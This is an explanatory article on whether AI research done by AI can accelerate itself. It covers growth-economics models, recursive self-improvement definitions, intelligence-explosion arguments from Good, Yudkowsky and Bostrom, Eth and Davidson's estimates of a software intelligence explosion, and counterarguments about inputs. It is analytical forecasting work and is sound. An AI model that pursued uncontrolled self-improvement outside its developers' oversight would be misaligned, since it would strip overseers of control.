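# Exogenous and endogenous sources of AI progress, and whether AI can accelerate its own development

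## What exogenous and endogenous mean when applied to AI progress

An exogenous source of AI progress is one whose growth does not depend on what AI can do, such as the supply of trained researchers, the output of chip factories or investment. An endogenous source is help from AI systems themselves, such as a language model writing the code for an experiment on the next language model.

Until recently, AI progress was almost entirely exogenous. Companies hired more people and bought more chips, and their models got better. AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which raises the question of whether AI can accelerate its own development. If it can, the acceleration might continue even after the supply of people, chips and money stopped growing, which would slow exogenous progress.

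### The distinction in growth economics

The terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" come from economists' attempts to explain why countries get richer. In 1956 Robert Solow published a model in which a country's output depends on its machines, its workers and its level of technology. Each additional machine per worker raises output by less than the last, so lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology. Solow chose to treat technology as exogenous, meaning that his model took its rate of improvement as given and did not explain it. In such a model, according to *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (Romer, 1994), "the technology improves for reasons that are outside the model." According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of research on invention, Solow knew that technical change might itself be endogenous.

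Economists who use this framework measure technical change as the growth in output per worker that extra capital does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI researchers usually estimate progress in algorithms the same way, as the gain in capability that extra computing power does not explain. Both methods measure the size of the improvement but do not identify who or what made it.

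Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained growth within the model itself by tracing it to firms that invest in research because they expect a profit. Ideas can sustain growth where machines cannot, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Once somebody has written the code, a million workers can use it, but they each need their own computer.

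Many of the early models built on research implied that a larger research workforce brings permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this, and proposed a revision. Research still produces growth in the revised model, but the long-run rate depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth. Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth, and only a growing number keeps the rate steady. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, illustrates it. Chip density grew by a steady rate of about 35 percent a year for decades, yet Jones reports that a doubling came to require 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early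 1970s.

In this theory, AI is a possible replacement for human researchers. Jones writes that growth could speed up if machines can take over from people in producing ideas. Jones also concluded that, among humans, better researchers probably could not substitute for more researchers, because education raises a person's productivity only by a limited amount. It is much less clear that this limit applies to software, which a company can both improve and copy.

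Exogenous and endogenous mean different things in economics and in the debate about AI. Romer and Jones call research endogenous even when people do all of it, because their models include it. In the AI debate, human researchers count as exogenous, because the question is what depends on AI. An engineer who invents a faster training method without AI's help is therefore an endogenous source of economic growth in their models, but an exogenous source of AI progress.

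### What produces AI capability

Capability has no natural unit, so discussions of its growth rely on two measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single scale. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues from Epoch's data imply that a tenfold increase in training computing power goes with a gain of about 15 points. A straight-line rise in the index over time therefore corresponds to computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, multiplying at a constant rate. The second measure is AECI, an internal version of the index at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

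The other measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon usually completes more than half of the tasks shorter than that and fewer than half of the longer ones. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure. Both measures describe finished models, so a rise in either could come from more chips, better algorithms or better data.

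Cunningham and eight other economists split the making of a model into two stages. In one, training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency determine how capable the model is. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a laboratory can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its efficiency has tripled. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the other stage, human researchers and existing AI systems work together to raise this efficiency, and they need compute to test their ideas.

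The need for experimental compute is easy to underestimate. Labs use training compute for a model's final training run and experimental compute for everything they try along the way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

| Input | Who or what supplies it | How the supply can come to depend on AI |
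|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Universities and the labor market | AI revenue pays for more hiring |
| AI researchers | Existing models, running on chips that the laboratory sets aside for them | Their skill depends on AI from the start; their number also depends on chips |
| Training compute | Chipmakers, data center builders, power companies and investors | AI revenue pays for chips, and AI helps to design them |
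| Experimental compute | The laboratory's stock of chips, which it divides between research and final training | A larger stock, paid for by AI revenue, leaves more for experiments |
| Data | People who write and label material, and firms that sell it | Models generate training data and help to build practice tasks |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Research by people and AI systems | AI makes or speeds up a larger share of the discoveries |

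Exogenous and endogenous sources of progress are hardest to separate in algorithmic efficiency, which a laboratory cannot buy the way it buys chips. A person may have the idea for a better training method, a model may write the code, and thousands of chips may run the test, and the improvement depends on all three.

### Why the answer depends on the boundary

Whether an input to AI progress is exogenous or endogenous depends on the boundary of the system being modeled. For example, a laboratory might buy a chip with income from its chatbot. In a model of a single research team, the chip is exogenous because the team gets a fixed allotment of computing power that its discoveries don't change. In a model of the whole economy, the chip is endogenous because income from AI paid for it. A claim that AI progress is "mostly exogenous" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies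 the boundary.

Cunningham and colleagues use both boundaries. Their simpler models hold computing power and data constant, which isolates the effect of AI on algorithms. In a later model, AI raises output, which pays for more computing power. Output there can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, so the boundary can also be drawn around a firm, which is an intermediate size. Some funding is still hard to classify with that boundary, because leading laboratories finance their spending more from investors than from customers. An investment depends on AI capability if the latest model impressed the investor, but not if the money would have gone into technology companies anyway, and outsiders can't tell which is the case.

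Human researchers are also hard to classify as exogenous or endogenous. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats the thing that improves itself as an entire research and development system, which may include human researchers. Including them does not make their work a contribution from AI. Burtsev separates the system's baseline rate of progress, which is exogenous, from its recursive gain, which is the extra research productivity that results from better AI.

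Burtsev also shows that looking at one company alone can miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose one laboratory publishes a training method, a rival uses it to build a better coding model, and the first laboratory then adopts that model for its own research. The coding model comes from outside the first laboratory, but it is part of a feedback loop within the industry. In Burtsev's equations, an industry can amplify its own improvements even when no company does so alone.

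The period under study also matters, because AI progress can change the world's stock of chips only a little in six months but a great deal in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main numerical estimate partly because those loops are slower. That choice is reasonable for forecasting the next year or two but poor for forecasting the next twenty.

### Two counterfactual tests

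Once the boundary is set, there are two ways to sort the sources by asking what would happen if some were missing. The first is to remove AI's help, keep the people and chips the same, and ask how much progress remains. The second is to hold the outside inputs fixed, keep AI's help, and ask whether progress keeps getting faster.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A laboratory improves its algorithmic efficiency by 50 percent a year. It then adopts AI tools that double its research output, and efficiency grows by 100 percent the next year. Without the tools, growth would fall back to 50 percent, so AI caused all of the acceleration.

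Now suppose that the laboratory stops hiring and buying chips. Its efficiency has doubled, so it needs twice as much absolute improvement to double again. Better models help, but later improvements are harder to find. Suppose that, on net, absolute improvement per year rises by 50 percent instead of the 100 percent needed to double again. Growth is then 75 percent in the next year and, if the same relationship holds, about 59 percent in the year after. The acceleration fades even though AI caused it. If absolute improvement rose by more than 100 percent with each doubling of efficiency, growth would keep speeding up with the same staff and chips.

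Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of the withdrawal type. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A company could meet both conditions even if its acceleration still depended on next year's chips.

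Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed milestones for automation based on the effects of removing either the people or the AI systems from a field. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects them. A field reaches "adequacy" when it could still produce some output without any humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity.

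These milestones show why there is no unique answer to the common question of what percentage of progress comes from AI. Before adequacy, removing the humans would eliminate all progress. If removing only the AI at that point would eliminate half, the two losses add up to 150 percent. They overlap because people and AI systems work together on the same discoveries. A defensible claim has to specify what would be removed and how much progress would be lost.

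AI's contribution also depends on when the comparison starts. If a laboratory switched off its AI tools tomorrow, it would keep every algorithm they had already helped to find. The resulting slowdown would therefore measure AI's contribution to the current speed of research. A laboratory that had never had the tools would also lack those algorithms, and the gap between it and the real laboratory would be larger. Nobody has run either experiment on a whole laboratory, so estimates have to come from surveys, models and trials on smaller tasks.

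### Four claims that people run together

Cunningham and colleagues separate four ideas that often travel under one name:

- *Feedback loop*: the outputs of a system today return as its inputs tomorrow.
- *R&D automatability*: AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in exogenous inputs.
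- *Intelligence explosion*: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

The weakest of these claims is that a feedback loop exists, and hardly anyone disputes it. Engineers use computers to design computers, and most technologies contribute in some way to their own improvement. AI has had such loops for a long time, so the important question is how strong they are.

Automatability describes what AI is able to do, so a company whose AI could do all of its research might still employ people because organizations change slowly or regulations require it. More importantly, automatability does not guarantee acceleration. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This conclusion does not follow from the ability to design better machines alone, because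 a fully automated laboratory's progress could still slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if every idea has to wait for a free cluster of chips.

Conversely, acceleration could become self-sustaining while people still do part of the work, if an increase in capability speeds up further research enough. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In that model, feedback becomes self-amplifying when the gain from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research, which need not happen at any particular level of capability. Speed alone does not show whether progress is self-amplifying. A laboratory with many people and chips can progress quickly without self-amplification, and a process that has just become self-amplifying can at first be too slow to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

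The strict definition of an intelligence explosion is mathematical. Suppose that capability doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, so capability becomes infinite. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, growth still gets faster without limit, but the total time also grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call the first case a Type II growth explosion and the second a Type I.

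In the simplest models, feedback that stays above the threshold by a constant margin leads to infinity in finite time. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change as AI improves. Acceleration may sustain itself for a while and then run into a shortage of data or computing power, or an algorithm with little room left for improvement. This would fall well short of an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but it could still compress several years of progress into one.

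### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Writers have used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for nearly all of these ideas. Cunningham quotes definitions from six decades of writing, and they differ in what improves, how much of the work AI must do, and what has to follow. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the phrase to a "seed AI", a single program "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early AI designing an improved version of itself, in a process that "might continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion". Bostrom's definition of RSI doesn't require the explosion to happen.

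Recent definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) describe companies and research programs more than a single piece of software, but they still differ. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserved the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that AI had not reached that point. The same month, Clark's newsletter distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Also in 2026, the economist Tom Davidson and colleagues described AI systems that "become increasingly capable of designing and improving themselves", which makes RSI a matter of degree.

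In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the four definitions, compare how people use the term RSI. By their account, Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark require full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree about everything happening inside a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. If RSI is defined most broadly, as any process in which AI contributes to making better AI, it began long ago, and that fact is of very little use for predicting the future. Whitfill and Cunningham decided against using RSI as a technical term, and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

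## The view that AI research done by AI will sustain its own acceleration

People who expect self-sustaining acceleration point out that AI research is intellectual work. If AI systems can do all of it, every improvement in AI also improves the workforce that produces the next one. Research labor then grows with the technology, so progress can keep getting faster even on a fixed stock of chips.

### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's constant brains

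*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

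The argument also needs a premise about how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose a 10-point gain in a machine's intelligence lets it design a successor that gains 5 more, which then designs one that gains 2.5. The gains continue indefinitely, but their total never exceeds 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore identified the key issue as the "proportionality thesis", the thesis that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed.

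In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment and introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in six-inch steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then stabilized. A final twelve-inch pull brought k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. While k was below 1, every lasting rise required someone to pull the rod further, but once k passed 1, the reaction grew by itself. Yudkowsky asks whether AI systems that use their abilities to improve themselves would have a k above 1.

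Yudkowsky expects AI's growth to run well above the human trend, mainly because an AI could reinvest in its own size, speed and algorithms. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, and people used the gains to invent more. But nobody could use the gains to enlarge human brains, speed up neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms, so all recorded technological progress came from brains of essentially the same design.

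This argument implies that trends such as Moore's law should change once AI does the research. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart showing Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would supply the effort needed to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. In his view, the pace of Moore's law should be "a function of the engineers", so faster engineers should produce a faster trend.

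The simplest version of that calculation assumes that chips double in speed every 18 months and that the engineers are programs running on those chips. After the first doubling the engineers think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third takes 4.5. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky expects physical limits to intervene, and claims only that research should go substantially faster when researchers' work also makes them think faster. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

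The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from earlier changes in the pace of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that a trend may not continue when its causes change, a point economists call the Lucas critique. This is a good reason to distrust simply extending Moore's law, but it does not establish how large k would be. Yudkowsky concedes that the model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

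### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than people's. Before the crossover, the effort put into improving the system grows when its owners hire people or buy equipment. After it, the effort also grows because the system has become more capable.

Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, optimization power rises as the system improves, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

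The crossover therefore marks a change in who does the work, much like Cotra's parity milestone, and a system could pass it without any self-sustaining acceleration. Determining whether acceleration follows requires a way to compare the growth of AI labor with the growing difficulty of research.

### The argument in economic form

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this comparison for AI software. They imagine that AI systems become able to do every task in AI research, and that the stock of hardware stays fixed after that. They define a software intelligence explosion as software progress that keeps accelerating under those conditions.

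Their simplest model is a laboratory with enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling.

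Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. If the first doubling takes two months and each one requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one. Infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes two months.

The more general version uses the central equation of Jones's semi-endogenous growth theory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the derivation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labor. Then:

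absolute improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The number δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by a factor of only about 1.5. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

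growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

While people do the research, the amount of research labor, L, does not depend on efficiency, A. With a fixed staff and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by about 29 percent. If λ is 0.6, the laboratory needs about 78 percent more researchers for each doubling to keep the growth rate steady.

Once AI does the research, the amount of labor depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. If C is the computing power set aside for them, then L = C × A. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips, just as in the laboratory that writes papers. Substituting C × A for L gives:

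absolute improvement in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if the exponent λ − β is positive, even though C is fixed, and falls if it is negative. Equivalently, the growth rate rises if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. Here r is the percentage growth in efficiency that one percent growth in research labor sustains over the long run.

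| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human researchers needed per doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady | 78 percent | 152 percent |
| Extra AI researchers that each doubling supplies on fixed chips | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling, once AI does the research | up about 7 percent | down about 13 percent |
| Returns to research, r = λ/β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
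| Exponent on A, 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency supplies more extra researchers than the next doubling needs, so progress accelerates. The acceleration is gentle at first, because efficiency has to double ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency in the equation would become infinite after about 15 years.

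With β at 0.8, the extra researchers are too few to keep growth steady, and the growth rate halves after five doublings. A laboratory could prevent this by adding about 26 percent more computing power for its AI researchers with each doubling. That is much less than the 152 percent more people it would have needed before automation, but steady growth would still depend on buying chips, an outside input, even with AI doing all the research.

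Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas Eth and Davidson use it for the returns to research. Both numbers exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but they usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.5 and the returns to research are 2.

The equation also describes something narrower than Good's explosion. Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the number of AI researchers in the model keeps growing without any of them becoming more intelligent. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence. Yudkowsky would expect that improvement to make a large difference. He ranks adding more minds below making them bigger or faster, and ranks better design highest, because he thinks no number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of a human.

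### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Researchers can estimate the returns to research before AI takes over the research itself. Eth and Davidson define these returns, r, as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so r is above 1 if efficiency has been doubling faster than effort. They draw most of their estimates of r from an analysis by Epoch AI.

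| Field | Central estimate of r | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning, the method behind current AI |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in computing power |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | Mostly does not involve deep learning |
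| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 | Mostly does not involve deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Uses American programming jobs and computer science degrees to measure research effort |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant of these. Over the decade, the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. That count doesn't account for changes in the average quality of researchers or in how much of their time they spent on efficiency. Eth and Davidson also report that a preliminary Epoch analysis of language models gave an r at least as high.

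The estimate for algorithms in general is much less reliable. In one study, the typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 4. But most programmers do not invent algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure.

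The image recognition data also measure a different efficiency from the one in the equation. They track the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson argue that the two improve at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, the efficiency of running the systems doubled every 15 months and the efficiency of training them every 16. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient training also lets a laboratory build a larger and more capable model with the same computing power.

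Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning or better tools, multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They think this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that do not show up as efficiency might plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Both factors are judgments, and if separate groups of researchers produced these gains, their work should also count toward research effort. With these adjustments, the best guess for r becomes roughly 1 to 4.

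Eth and Davidson then lower their estimate because past progress occurred while computing power was growing. More chips allowed more experiments and let researchers look for algorithms that work only at larger scales. With hardware fixed, their best guess falls to roughly 0.5 to 2, a range whose geometric midpoint is the threshold of 1. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI can do all AI research and that social factors do not prevent the explosion.

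Whether r is above 1 determines if progress accelerates after automation, but replacing human researchers with AI could also cause a large jump in speed by itself. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. Early versions might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. In that case, even ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people until efficiency improved. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that automation might shorten this to a month or two.

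After such a jump, even slowing progress could be fast. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025 from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures don't account for researchers getting in each other's way, which would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

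### The objection that ideas get harder to find

In the equation, the explosion that Good called unquestionable does not happen if β exceeds λ. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, called the "intelligence fizzle", in which the gain is only the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that put a million units of work into improving itself would gain about 14 units. If it reinvested those 14 units along with the original million, it would still gain only about 14, so self-improvement would stall almost immediately.

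Yudkowsky replies that the historical record does not show such steep diminishing returns. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. Both examples count against the extreme version. They are weaker evidence about the threshold in the equation, because they do not compare the improvement with the growth in research effort. Epoch's analysis does make that comparison, and computer chess is the one field in it whose central estimate of r falls below 1.

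Yudkowsky also argues that a regular increase in difficulty could not have prevented an explosion without also preventing Moore's law. If the difficulty of improving chips rose steeply enough to stop AI engineers from accelerating, human engineers would have made slower-than-exponential progress. Chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AI took over the work, and he sees no reason to expect that coincidence.

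This argument works only if the number of human engineers stayed roughly constant, and it did not. When β is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, human research produces steady exponential growth as long as the workforce expands by 152 percent with each doubling of the technology level. If AI takes over the same research on a fixed stock of chips, growth fades, even though β and λ are unchanged. A steady past trend is therefore compatible with AI-driven growth either accelerating or fading. To distinguish between the two, we need to know whether the technology improved faster than research effort grew.

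Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson that put r well above 1 for computer hardware, at about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high because they attribute all the improvement to research spending, when some of it came from factory experience and economies of scale. Even so, they support Yudkowsky's conclusion about chips better than the steadiness of Moore's law does. They do not settle whether r exceeds 1 for software on fixed hardware, where estimates fall both above and below 1.

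Eth and Davidson accept that r cannot stay above 1 forever. There is a limit to how good an algorithm can be on a fixed set of chips, and as software approaches that limit, r must fall to zero. They argue that the limit is probably far above the level of the first AI systems able to do all AI research. By a rough calculation, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. Training the largest AI models in 2025 took nearly a hundred times as many, so it should be possible to make training much more efficient. That leaves room for many doublings, but their pace still depends on how much research each one takes.

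## The view that people, chips and data supplied from outside set the pace

Skeptics of self-sustaining acceleration argue that most of AI companies' progress has come from using ever more researchers, chips and data. AI tools may speed up the work, but in this view progress will slow when the supply of these inputs stops growing so fast.

### The precedent of Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that Moore's law came to require 18 times as much research effort. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, productivity halves every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort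 every decade to keep the same pace.

Better computers helped engineers design chips, but not enough to spare companies from hiring more researchers. A chart of transistor counts leaves out this hiring, so someone who saw only the chart could easily have concluded that chips improved by their own momentum. Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a wide range of other industries, products and firms.

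Moore's law is evidence that a steady trend in a technology can depend on very unsteady inputs. It does not show that automated research would fade, since Davidson estimates that the returns to research on computer hardware are well above 1.

### How fast AI's inputs have grown

The inputs to AI have grown much faster than the research workforce behind chips ever did. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates:

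| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times | Since 2010 |
| Worldwide stock of AI chips | About 3.3 times | Estimate from 2026 |
| Staff of leading laboratories | 2 to 3 times | 2023–2025 |

The staff figures include people who do no research, so they are only a rough guide to the number of researchers. Even so, a laboratory that doubles or triples its staff every year grows 18-fold in about three to four years, whereas the chip industry took more than four decades.

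Growth like this has to end. A laboratory with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would employ almost 300 million people after ten years. The supply of chips can keep growing for longer, but it depends on factories, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

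Algorithmic efficiency has also grown quickly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models and estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over roughly a decade, efficiency grew 22,000-fold, while the compute companies used grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, compute supplied about three-fifths of the combined growth and efficiency the rest.

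Later estimates of the gain in efficiency are higher. The 2024 estimate amounts to almost threefold a year for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues was 3.5-fold a year for the whole training process. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Unlike the 2024 estimate, the tenfold figure includes post-training, the later phase in which laboratories train a model to reason and carry out tasks, so the difference between them is not evidence that progress sped up.

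All these numbers are very uncertain. In Ho's review, the error bars on published estimates for pretraining ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The 2024 model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. Ho considers this objection potentially devastating.

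### What the efficiency figure contains

Researchers treat any gain that remains after adjusting for training compute as efficiency. Better algorithms could have produced that gain, but so could cleaner data, practice questions that resemble the test, or help from a larger model.

Counting only the compute for a model's last training run can make spending on chips look like an improvement in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example of a model trained with help from a larger one, learned to imitate a language model called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train, but its developers could not have achieved this without the compute already used to train BERT.

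Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimate the contribution of researchers without relying on such a remainder. Their equation for research output is:

output = constant × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The exponents are elasticities, so one percent more researchers raises output by 0.8 percent, and one percent more compute raises it by 0.2 percent. Douglas and Verstyuk took these numbers from the accounts of the American research industry, where payroll makes up about 80 percent of value added. In standard economic theory, an input's share of income in a competitive industry equals its elasticity. They then compared the equation with five decades of AI papers, patents, chess ratings and benchmark results, and found a reasonable fit.

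Researchers' share of progress depends on how fast their numbers grew as well as on their elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.8 does not mean that they caused 80 percent of it. Suppose a field doubles its compute in a year and hires 5 percent more researchers. The extra compute raises output by about 15 percent, and the extra researchers raise it by about 4 percent. Compute contributes more because it grew so much faster, and Douglas and Verstyuk still call Moore's law the primary driver of AI progress.

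The 80 percent figure probably overstates the importance of researchers at the leading laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. By the same reasoning, the elasticity for researchers at those laboratories would be closer to one-third. The equation also underpredicts recent progress on benchmarks, which Douglas and Verstyuk attribute partly to AI's growing share of the world's computing power. Both corrections make chips more important, and chips are also an outside input, so neither helps the case for self-improvement. But the equation has no term for research done by AI, so it cannot show how much AI's help would add.

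### Efficiency gains that need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the inventions they tested, including the Transformer itself, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data and other methods they could not test brought the total to about 76, almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

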